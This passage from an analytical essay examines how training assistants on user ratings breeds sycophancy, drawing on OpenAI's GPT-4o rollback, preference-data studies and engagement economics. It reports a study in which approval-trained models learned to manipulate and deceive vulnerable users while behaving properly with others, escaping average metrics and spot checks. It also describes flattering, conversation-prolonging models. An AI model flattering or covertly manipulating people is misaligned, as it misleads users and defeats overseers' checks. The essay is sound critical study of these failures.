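The study didn't measure retention, since participants had agreed to take part every weekday. But a developer that rewarded return visits could end up rewarding this kind of attachment, even though its users were enjoying the product less. The wording of the question also matters. When Kirk and colleagues asked how helpful the chatbot was, the eager versions scored no higher than the reserved ones, and that didn't change over the month. People could apparently tell a likable assistant from a useful one when asked about each separately, but a heart or a thumbs-up combines the two judgments.

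### Learning which users to please

An assistant can collect more approval by flattering only some users. It sees the whole conversation before it answers, so training can teach it to behave differently with different people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, an early study with simulated users, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models to maximize user approval and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving properly with the others.

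Simulated users may be easier to read and manipulate than real ones, so the experiment can't establish how often this happens in products. But it shows why average approval is a poor safeguard. Suppose that manipulation raises approval among the vulnerable 2 percent of users from 60 to 95 percent and changes nothing for anyone else. Average approval rises by 0.7 percentage points, which would look like a small success in an A/B test. An employee who read conversations from 100 random users would find two vulnerable users on average, with a 13 percent chance of finding none.

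In Meta's experiment, the gains in hearts were largest in companionship and relationship support, where lonely or distressed users are likely to be overrepresented. In these conversations, a developer has the strongest incentive to let the assistant please people and the most reason to check why users approve, although the larger gains aren't evidence of manipulation.

### When the pleasing answer is the better one

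Pleasing answers often deserve high ratings. A frightened patient may take in more from a kind explanation than a blunt one, and someone with a sound business plan should hear that it is sound. Users are also the best judges of what they enjoy. If agreeable answers are usually good ones, users who prefer them could mostly be responding to quality.

Early research couldn't settle this. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzed comparisons that Anthropic bought from crowd workers. It described each pair of answers by 23 features and estimated how much each one affected the workers' choice. All else equal, workers preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs, but matching a belief is a fault only when the belief is wrong or unsupported.

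In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sorted comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid. They used a model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user. They then calculated the share of comparisons in which people chose the answer that agreed more, minus the share in which they chose the one that agreed less. The first of the three datasets contains choices by Anthropic's crowd workers, who had been told to choose as if they had written the request themselves. The second comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers to their own questions. The third, Community Alignment, contains choices by annotators from five countries and was designed to capture diverse values.

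| User's claim | Anthropic's crowd workers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Disputed moral claim | +14.7 points | +19.6 points | +3.3 points |
| Invalid moral claim | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the overall preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate. This fits the crowd workers, who favored agreement much more with valid factual claims than with invalid moral claims. It fits Chatbot Arena users less well. They favored agreement most when it validated an invalid moral claim, and their preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 points on high-stakes claims. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three datasets to production feedback because its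 users judge answers to their own questions. But the datasets also differ in topics and in the models that wrote the answers, so whether people judged answers to their own questions can't be the only explanation for the different results.

Even if ratings reward flattery, much of a model's sycophancy may come from earlier training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three open models after each training stage. Models that had only learned to imitate example answers already showed at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The results suggest that a developer would still have a sycophancy problem if it stopped training on ratings from its own product, but they don't show how much sycophancy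 those ratings add, because the models in the study learned from public data.

To find out whether ratings reward pleasantness or quality, a developer could vary the two separately. It would take questions with known answers, write a correct and an incorrect reply to each, and write both in a warm and a plain style. Suppose the shares of thumbs-up came out like this:

| | Plain | Warm |
|---|---|---|
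| Incorrect | 50% | 65% |
| Correct | 60% | 75% |

Here correctness adds 10 points and warmth adds 15. The best-rated reply is both correct and warm, so on most questions the ratings would do no harm. But when the truth is unwelcome, the model can't easily be both, and it is rewarded more for a warm, wrong reply (65 percent) than for a plain, correct one (60 percent). If correctness added 30 points and warmth 5, the ratings would be a much safer reward.

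Warmth and agreement need separate tests, since an assistant can tell someone kindly that they are wrong. A developer could compare how users rate agreeing and disagreeing replies to claims that outside judges had already found valid or invalid. If users only wanted good answers, they would favor replies that agreed with valid claims and disagreed with invalid ones. Chatbot Arena's voters didn't follow this pattern on moral questions.

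Many personal questions have no known answer, and for those the best evidence is a later judgment by the same person. A developer could randomly give users a more or a less agreeable reply, ask for a rating at once, and ask again a few weeks later how the advice had worked out. If the agreeable reply was better, users should still rate it higher the second time. People can convince themselves that the advice was good, and many won't answer the second request, so the developer would also need an outcome that doesn't depend on opinion, such as whether a user who asked which television to buy later returned it.

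## How OpenAI used ChatGPT ratings

OpenAI trained GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025, on two kinds of user feedback. The first, used from the start, was users' choices between two answers. The second was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI added as an extra reward when training an update it released on April 25, 2025. The update made ChatGPT so sycophantic that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI has published two accounts of what went wrong, and employees, most of them unnamed, have given reporters more details.

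### Side-by-side choices

ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers to the same prompt and asks the user to pick one. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that it did this millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the choices. Employees called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". One person who worked on the model described it as training a language model "to copy the users" and then maximizing the score. This matches the usual pairwise reward model, with users in place of hired labelers.

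OpenAI could hardly have paid for that many judgments. But some users who see two answers don't choose between them, and others choose after barely reading them, so there are fewer useful judgments than pairs shown.

Before GPT-4o's release, versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. OpenAI also put a version anonymously on LM Arena, the public comparison website formerly called Chatbot Arena, where it did far better than expected.

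These results are compatible because a user can quickly tell which of two draft emails sounds better, but few can check a physics derivation as quickly. Better emails are a real improvement that a science test wouldn't measure. However, LM Arena couldn't confirm that the answers were better in any other way, because its visitors make the same kind of choice as ChatGPT's users. A model trained to win such comparisons on ChatGPT should also win them on LM Arena.

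OpenAI kept relying on user preferences in later updates, although some employees had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for August 2024 describe a new version of GPT-4o that users "tend to prefer", and company sources told VentureBeat that user feedback had led to it. OpenAI admitted that it couldn't yet explain in detail how the new answers differed. Without that explanation, a developer can't tell whether users prefer a new model because it writes more clearly or because it flatters them more.

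### An extra reward for thumbs ratings

OpenAI tests many small changes separately before combining them in a ChatGPT update. The April 2025 update changed how the model used feedback, newer data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. One of the changes was the extra reward for thumbs ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI concluded that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company believed that the combined changes weakened the model's main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

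A simple example shows how separate tests can miss such a problem. Suppose that the main reward scores a candid answer 0.2 points above a flattering one. Each of three changes then moves 15 percent of the total weight from the main reward to something that scores the flattering answer 0.3 points higher. After $m$ changes, the candid answer's lead is:

$$0.2\,(1-0.15m) - 0.3 \times 0.15m = 0.2 - 0.075m$$

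In this invented example, the candid answer still scores 0.125 points higher than the flattering one with one change, so a team that tests each change alone finds nothing wrong. With two changes, the lead shrinks to 0.05 points. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.025 points higher, and training pushes the model toward flattery. OpenAI hasn't explained how a change such as more recent data would weaken the main reward.

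Accounts of why the GPT‑4o update was sycophantic differ in how much they attribute to user ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its longer account of May 2, it listed thumbs ratings as one of several likely contributors but said they are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The firmest diagnosis comes from the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the teams examining the update found that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

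It is also unclear whether thumbs ratings were new in the April update. In its first statement, OpenAI described them as a signal it routinely used to teach its models, so the update may only have given them a separate reward or more influence.

Free user feedback reduced the influence of OpenAI's main reward, which the company had more reason to trust. It is harder to tell how much the feedback displaced paid judgment, because OpenAI has not disclosed what the main reward consisted of. Some of it probably came from paid labels, and some may have come from AI feedback.

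### The decision to release

OpenAI more clearly overrode paid judgment when it decided whether to release the update. Engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o and tested the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety in an A/B test with some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, OpenAI gave weight to return rates. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled that the company had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track usage. He said this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage should matter.

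HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which employees spend time talking with a new model. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test that could have confirmed or refuted this impression, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

OpenAI released HH anyway and later called the decision "the wrong call". The published and unpublished accounts agree on the decision but differ on what the company knew at the time.

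| | OpenAI | Employees quoted by Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | The few users who tried the update seemed to like it | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily |
| Testers' objection | Some felt that the model was slightly off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | Model Behavior opened a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy |
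| Reason for the release | Positive signals from users | Performance metrics outweighed the team's objection |

If OpenAI's account is complete, its testers sensed a problem but nobody identified it as sycophancy. According to the employees, the company had identified it and released the model anyway. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but didn't record it in the formal test results.

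The A/B test involved far more people than the vibe check, but it was weaker evidence on this point. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, so a model trained to please users was likely to pass whether or not it was sycophantic. Suppose that OpenAI initially saw a 20 percent chance that the update was too sycophantic. A good update would pass the A/B test 90 percent of the time and a sycophantic one 85 percent. Testers would object to 20 percent of good updates and 70 percent of sycophantic ones. Given a passed A/B test and an objection, the odds that the update is too sycophantic are:

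$$\frac{0.20}{0.80} \times \frac{0.85}{0.90} \times \frac{0.70}{0.20} \approx 0.83$$

Odds of 0.83 are a 45 percent chance. The A/B test alone would have lowered the chance only from 20 percent to 19, while the testers' objection more than doubled it. On these invented but plausible figures, OpenAI should have given more weight to a few uneasy employees than to a large group of satisfied users.

### The rollback

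OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. In the release notes, it promised subtle changes that would make ChatGPT more proactive and didn't mention thumbs ratings. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was flattering them. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

Late Sunday night, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, a process that took about 24 hours.

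Users' ratings had helped cause the problem by rewarding flattery, and their written complaints exposed it and explained what was wrong. The people in the A/B test and the people who complained may not have disagreed much. If most users slightly prefer a flattering answer and a few strongly dislike it, it will still get more votes.

OpenAI had received an earlier warning in March 2025, when Sam Altman, its chief executive, and other company leaders got emails from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. They wrote that it understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. A system that learned from ratings would probably have counted those conversations as successes.

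The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March. It had reached second place on LM Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*). But GG was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

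GG's sycophancy complicates the case against thumbs ratings. If OpenAI introduced the extra reward only in April, that reward can't explain the behavior of a model released in March. The side-by-side choices are a plausible cause, since OpenAI had trained on them for about a year. Imitation of example answers is another, since it was enough to make other models sycophantic in the tests by Yang and colleagues. If OpenAI had removed only the thumbs reward, it would still have had a model that its chief executive considered too flattering.

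### What OpenAI promised to change

The clearest changes OpenAI promised in its May 2 account were to its release decisions. The company said that problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It would give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. Under these rules, the Model Behavior team's objection could have blocked HH's release.

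OpenAI's commitments about training were vaguer. In its first statement, it promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that feedback signals would not become too powerful. OpenAI did not set a limit on the weight of those signals in either statement, or rule out using thumbs ratings as a reward signal.

The effect of rewarding long-term satisfaction also depends on how the developer measures satisfaction. People in the A/B test came back to HH more often, so rewarding return visits might have favored the same flattering model.

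In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew another update, this time because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. It had released the new version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers. Such monitoring can catch a problem without waiting for users to complain, but only if the developer already knows what to look for.

### Users' anger at GPT-5

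GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, and OpenAI described it as "less effusively agreeable". In OpenAI's own targeted tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5 percent with GPT-4o to under 6 percent with GPT-5, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article. In the company's early measurements from real use, excessive agreement fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying ones.

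Many users found GPT-5 cold, and some felt that they had lost a friend. Others complained that OpenAI had removed several older models from ChatGPT on the day GPT-5 arrived. Some subscribers said they needed time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model. The removal surprised even close observers such as Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. The anger is poor evidence of how many people wanted flattery, since users who had lost a familiar tool without warning had reason to complain even if the new one was better.

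Within days, Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying users. One of the model's supporters urged him on Reddit to see the strong bonds people had formed with it as a measure of success. They were a success by the standard of ratings and return visits, but OpenAI's rules for model behavior, revised that October, discourage an assistant from fostering emotional reliance.

OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer. The company said users would notice small touches such as "Good question" and that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the announcement and a complaint that "Great question!" was appearing in answers where it hadn't before. OpenAI's claim is plausible, because an assistant can be warm without agreeing with everything, but the company's internal tests had also looked good before it released HH.

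In October 2025, expert judgment and user feedback at OpenAI conflicted. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* describes an update made with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT respond to people in distress. After the update, 65 to 80 percent fewer responses fell short of the desired behavior. In the same month, Turley declared a "code orange" because the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The accompanying goals included increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that return visits matter because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

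### The code red memo

On Monday, December 1, 2025, Altman raised OpenAI's alert level to "code red", the highest of the three levels Quartz describes. Google's new Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on LM Arena. Altman told employees to delay other products and concentrate on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalization, AP reported. Side projects such as the video generator Sora were to pause for eight weeks.

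Altman's memo also called for "better use of user signals" and gave ranking first on LM Arena as an example of the intended result. Schechner and colleagues interpret this as a call to rely more on the source of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. They report that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from the rest. The memo's wording could also cover other uses of signals, such as testing models or finding faults.

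The leaderboard was a risky target in either case. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that voters on this website favored the more agreeable answer to an invalid moral claim by 23 points. A developer can climb the leaderboard with clearer and more accurate answers, but also by telling people they were right when they weren't.

OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to train on user signals. Someone who had worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that doing so had produced a "wow" bump in daily active users, well beyond a statistically significant one. The source gave no figure, so the effect is hard to judge. ChatGPT was growing quickly anyway, with daily messages rising almost sixfold in the year to June 2025. A count of total users could not separate the effect of the training from that growth, though an A/B test could. Some increase is believable, because OpenAI had seen in the test of HH that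 a more pleasing model brought people back more often.

A developer that trains on user ratings gets cheap labels and may also gain users, because the resulting model is more enjoyable. If a company had 100 million daily users and earned two cents a day from each, a 5 percent increase in users would be worth $36.5 million a year. Expert labels might produce better advice, but if users didn't notice the improvement, the company wouldn't see a comparable increase.

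An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company carefully balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing, and that this allowed it to make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable. But OpenAI also had expert testers, safety evaluations and A/B tests in April 2025, and it followed user feedback when it conflicted with them. The more important safeguard is the company's promise that testers' objections can stop a release, though the spokeswoman didn't say whether they ever had.

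### GPT-4o's retirement and the updates of 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries had reported hundreds of millions of daily users, so the true number may have been several times higher.

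The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it, because ChatGPT had offered the model only to paying users since August. If one user in 20 pays, 0.1 percent of all users is 2 percent of those with access. Even so, the great majority of paying users had evidently switched to other models, by choice or because GPT-5.2 was the default.

The remaining GPT-4o users sent thousands of messages to a live podcast on which Altman was a guest, and some tried to recreate the model through the API, where it was still available. They complained that GPT-5.2 was colder, partly because of safeguards meant to discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. A usage count gives a strongly attached user no more weight than someone who opened the model once out of curiosity. OpenAI relied on the count and retired GPT-4o on schedule, although business customers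 could keep it in their custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3.

OpenAI said that the complaints had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have more personality, better support for creative work and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. These settings let people choose a warmer assistant without making it warmer for everybody else.

In January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's default thinking time after observing that users preferred faster responses. Because users notice a delay at once but may not notice a slightly worse answer, following their preference for speed could make answers less accurate. OpenAI said it was looking for the best balance, and users could still choose longer thinking.

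GPT-5.3 Instant, released on March 3, had fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends. OpenAI wrote that the model's tone, relevance and conversational flow directly reflected user feedback. Less than two weeks later, another update reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…" at the end of answers. OpenAI didn't explain where the teasers came from. They invite another message, so training that rewarded continued conversations would have encouraged them, but the model could also have learned them from advertising and other text on the web.

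OpenAI did not disclose in any of these announcements how much weight thumbs ratings or side-by-side choices had in training. "Reflects user feedback" could mean that OpenAI rewarded the model for users' ratings, or that employees read complaints about caveats and changed the instructions for paid labelers. The risks differ greatly because employees who read complaints can reject a bad suggestion before it affects the model.

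OpenAI has also begun to focus more on work tools. DT Next's *High-wire act* reports that Fidji Simo, who led its products, called the need to catch up in productivity software another "code red". The company decided to invest in Codex, its coding product for businesses. Feedback on Codex can include whether the code runs and whether programmers keep it.

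## What a developer would lose by dropping user feedback

OpenAI continued to use user signals after the failed update of April 2025, probably not only because the labels were cheap. A developer that stopped training on user feedback could lose free judgments, knowledge of what users wanted, quick updates and some of its users. It could still read complaints, run A/B tests and, with permission, train on people's questions, which would reduce some of these losses.

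### Fit to real tasks and speed

Nie and colleagues trained two versions of the same model for Meta's character chatbots, one on prompts from conversations with the latest release and the other on prompts from conversations with older releases. In an A/B test, engagement per active user was 10.6 percent deeper with the first version. The rewards used in training came mainly from a model trained on paid annotators' choices, so much of the benefit of real traffic came from fresh prompts. A developer can keep using those prompts without rewarding the model for users' reactions, but would lose what people reveal only when they react, such as a constraint they forgot to mention.

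Reward models also need fresh judgments. One that Meta trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 predicted 72.5 percent of the choices in that month's batch but only 57.2 percent in October's. On choices that annotators made while chatting with the chat model themselves, its accuracy fell from 60.8 to 50.3 percent, which is about chance. But paid annotators supplied all these choices, and they helped Meta release eight versions of the chat model in the nine months after its public launch. A developer without user feedback could probably update its model monthly, but not every five hours, as Cursor does.

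### The developer's sum

Training on user feedback pays if the fees it saves and the revenue it adds exceed the costs it creates:

$$\text{net gain} = F + N a g - L - S$$

$F$ is the labeling fees saved in a year. $N$ is the number of users, $a$ is the yearly revenue from each, and $g$ is the increase in the share of users who stay. $L$ is the expected legal and reputational cost, and $S$ is the cost of safeguards, including staff to monitor how the feedback changes the model.

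If training on feedback raised retention by half a percentage point for a product with a billion users, 5 million more people would stay. At $10 a year each, they would bring in $50 million a year. The table compares that revenue with the fees for different numbers of paid comparisons, at the prices calculated earlier.

| Paid comparisons that user feedback replaces each year | Fees saved | Retention's share of the combined gain |
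|---|---|---|
| 40,000 by experts | $3.5 million | 93% |
| 300,000 by experts | $26 million | 66% |
| 1 million by experts | $87 million | 36% |
| 1 million quick ones by generalists | $6 million | 89% |

The two gains are equal at about 575,000 expert comparisons. Retention is the larger gain for a developer that would otherwise buy fewer, and NVIDIA's whole HelpSteer3 dataset has about 40,000. A developer that wanted expert judgments on every subject and in every language might need more than 575,000. OpenAI could afford that, since a million would cost less than a tenth of what it planned to spend on experts and practice software in 2025.

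The savings from user feedback are much smaller than the price of replacing all of it with equivalent expert labels. If users' ratings are right 55 percent of the time, ChatGPT's were worth $2.6 million a day in expert labels, or over $900 million a year. That would buy about 27 million single expert judgments at $35 each, but no developer would buy so many to learn which tone people like, because the later ones would add almost nothing.

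The $50 million is revenue. If answering a user's questions costs $6 a year, the gain shrinks to $20 million, the price of 230,000 expert comparisons. But the effect of higher retention grows over time. Suppose that 80 percent of users stay from one year to the next and 200 million new ones join, which keeps the total at a billion. If 80.5 percent stay instead, the product has 5 million extra users after one year, 17 million after five, and eventually almost 26 million. Those extra users would then bring in $256 million a year in revenue, more than most developers would plausibly save on comparisons.

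For a product with 10 million users, the same half-point of retention is worth $500,000 in the first year, which would buy fewer than 6,000 expert comparisons. The price of labels therefore matters more, relative to retention, for a small developer than for a large one.

### Does training on engagement bring people back?

The whole example depends on that half-point. The most direct public evidence is old and comes from a companion app. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers at Chai Research tested reward models on people chatting with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. The chatbot was GPT-J, a small open model that the researchers had trained further on novels. It wrote four answers to each message, and a reward model trained on users' behavior picked the one to show.

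New users were randomly divided among three such reward models and a version without one. The table shows the changes relative to that version, with margins of error of about 4.5 points on retention.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user sends another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
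| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward for continuation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. The reward for avoiding answers that users wanted replaced raised retention twice as much but barely lengthened conversations. A developer that judged retention by conversation length would have picked the wrong reward.

Irvine and colleagues report large gains, but only relative to a starting level they don't give. If 10 percent of users had still been active on day 30 without a reward model, the best one would have raised that to 13 percent. Their paper is visibly a draft, with an "X" in place of some results. GPT-J was a weak model by today's standards, so picking the best of four answers must often have meant discarding nonsense, which a current assistant produces much less often.

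Another of their tests supports this reading. Users gave the top rating of four stars to 84 percent of the answers they rated. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2 percent, which is within the margin of error, while one that predicted ratings of at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8 percent. Filtering out bad answers apparently mattered more than finding the best ones, and paid labelers can also recognize bad answers.

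The newer evidence from Meta covers a stronger model but a shorter period. Nie and colleagues tested each new version for seven days and measured breadth, the average share of days on which people used the chatbot, and depth, the amount of use per active person. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch did better than the ones they replaced. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. A week is too short to show whether people stay, and part of the gain came from new features. For instance, letting the chatbot make pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7 percent.

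User feedback also played only a small part in these gains. The main reward came from trained annotators who ranked answers by how engaging they were. Predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation helped to select training examples, but the team judged them too easy to game for use in reinforcement learning. Meta's results suggest that a developer can make a chatbot more engaging with paid labels. A developer that dropped user feedback could keep much of the retention gain, along with some of the risk, by telling its annotators to look for the same qualities.

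There is little public evidence for general assistants. OpenAI's users returned more often to the sycophantic version in its A/B test, and a former insider said that training on users' choices made the number of daily users jump, but OpenAI has published no figures for either. Meta reported only a correlation between hearts and retention. No developer appears to have published a randomized test that followed users for months and compared general assistants trained with and without user feedback.

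Large developers could easily measure $g$ for their own products. A test with the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in retention from 80 to 80.5 percent needs about 100,000 people in each group, or one ChatGPT user in 10,000. The companies may well know $g$ already and have little reason to publish it.

### Subscriptions, advertising and business contracts

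The value of a returning user depends on who pays. A subscriber to ChatGPT Go, the cheapest paid plan, pays $8 a month, or $96 a year, however many questions they ask. Long conversations only add to the developer's computing bill, so the developer wants the subscriber to renew but has no reason to prolong a chat that has already solved the problem. Flattery could still benefit the developer if it makes people renew.

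Advertising gives the developer a reason to want people to use its assistant more. Goldman (2026) reported on January 16 that OpenAI would start testing ads below ChatGPT's answers for free and Go users in the United States. Two days earlier, Google had said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. OpenAI's annualized ad revenue passed $100 million in under two months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put it at $1 billion on August 31. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in early December that the figure had been $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. The $2 billion figure is the safer guide to ordinary revenue, because advertisers spend unusually heavily around Cyber Monday.

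Divided among more than a billion weekly users, $2 billion is at most $2 per user, far below the $10 in the example. OpenAI's forecasts to investors, which Axios obtained, are much higher. Since $N \times a$ is total revenue, a half-point gain in retention is worth about half a percent of that revenue.

| ChatGPT advertising | Revenue per year | First-year value of a half-point gain |
|---|---|---|
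| Pace before the 2026 holidays | $2 billion | $10 million |
| Pace after Cyber Monday | $3 billion | $15 million |
| Forecast for 2027 | $11 billion | $55 million |
| Forecast for 2030 | $100 billion | $500 million |

The forecasts may be too high. OpenAI expected $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026, but the pace reported at different points in the year implies only about $1 billion. Still, if advertising grows roughly as planned, developers will be more tempted to train for engagement.

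Ads also make heavier use valuable apart from any effect on retention. If users sent 2 percent more messages and saw 2 percent more ads, the 2027 forecast would rise by $220 million, four times the value of the half-point gain in retention. A developer that relies on ads for revenue could therefore gain more from lengthening conversations than from retaining users, and the Chai tests suggest that these two goals require different rewards.

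Some conversations are worth far more to advertisers than others. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, argues that ads are useful when people are close to a decision, such as what to buy or where to go. Someone comparing dishwashers is a better audience than someone who has spent two hours talking about a breakup. Advertisers also gain little from an assistant whose recommendations people no longer trust. A developer that sells ads therefore has less reason to prolong every chat, but it still has an incentive to bring people back.

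Business contracts change this calculation more. The person who signs the contract may never use the assistant, and may choose it by testing whether it finishes the company's tasks. An employer would get poor value from a model that flatters employees but makes more mistakes. Business conversations also mostly stay out of training, and OpenAI's version for large companies has no ads (Fortune, 2026).

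Training for engagement can also weaken the abilities that businesses pay for. The last version of Meta's character model before the public launch scored 50.5 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 68.0 percent for the general model it was built from. On a test of basic programming, the score fell from 86.0 to 66.6 percent. User feedback can't be the cause, since the product had no public users yet. The loss in mathematics would matter more in a general assistant than in a character chatbot, which hardly needs it.

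For a developer with many business customers, a disappointing model can cost far more than a slightly less pleasing one, as OpenAI's recent trouble suggests. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months and 20 percent below the company's own expectations. According to the report, this was at least partly due to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which one early tester advised against using for coding. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, writes that customers had not increased their spending. The shortfall is about $12.5 billion, and if the model accounted for only a tenth of it, that would still be 25 times the $50 million in the example.

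### If competitors keep using it

A developer might accept a small loss of users if its rivals did too, but the competitive argument is that they won't. Suppose two developers have 500 million users each, and each user is worth $10 a year. If only one developer trains its assistant to please, 5 million users switch to it. This training also costs any developer that does it $20 million a year in safeguards and legal risk. Each cell in the table gives the change in yearly profit, first for developer A and then for developer B.

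| | B abstains | B trains to please |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 0, 0 | −$50 million, +$30 million |
| A trains to please | +$30 million, −$50 million | −$20 million, −$20 million |

A and B each earn more by training to please, whatever the other does, but when both do it, they end up $20 million worse off than if both had abstained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and good intentions at one company don't solve it. If safeguards and legal risk cost each developer $60 million instead of $20 million, however, each would do better by abstaining, whatever the other did. A law or a series of expensive lawsuits could therefore end the race without an agreement between the companies.

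Public leaderboards make it harder for a developer to drop user feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that voters on LM Arena tend to favor agreeable answers, so a developer that stops using feedback may fall in the rankings as well as lose users. Altman's "code red" memo showed how much OpenAI cared about these rankings.

How many users would leave is uncertain. OpenAI reduced excessive agreement in ChatGPT by more than two-thirds with GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people protested. Yet OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that weekly and daily users were still reaching record highs. This isn't a controlled comparison, because ChatGPT was growing for many reasons and might have grown faster with a more flattering model. But it makes it less likely that users would leave a more candid assistant in large numbers.

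Competitors have also won users in other ways. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) describes how Google gained ground in autumn 2025 with a strong new model, a popular image generator and access through products that already had billions of users. Visits to Gemini's website rose 14.3 percent in November, while visits to ChatGPT's fell for the second time that year. In response, Altman postponed OpenAI's advertising plans. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 40 percent of the business market and OpenAI had 27 percent. OpenAI disputes the estimate, and Menlo owns a stake in Anthropic.

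### Does usage data give a lasting lead?

A stronger version of the competitive argument is that the loss grows over time. More users produce more feedback, which improves the product, which attracts more users. A developer that left this loop would fall further behind each year. The investment firm Greylock makes this case in *RL in Real Life*, which calls a product that learns from its users "the biggest self-reinforcing product moat" (an advantage that rivals can't easily copy). Greylock invests in companies that hope to build such products, but it concedes that "the jury is still out" and that most of the companies it spoke to were only experimenting.

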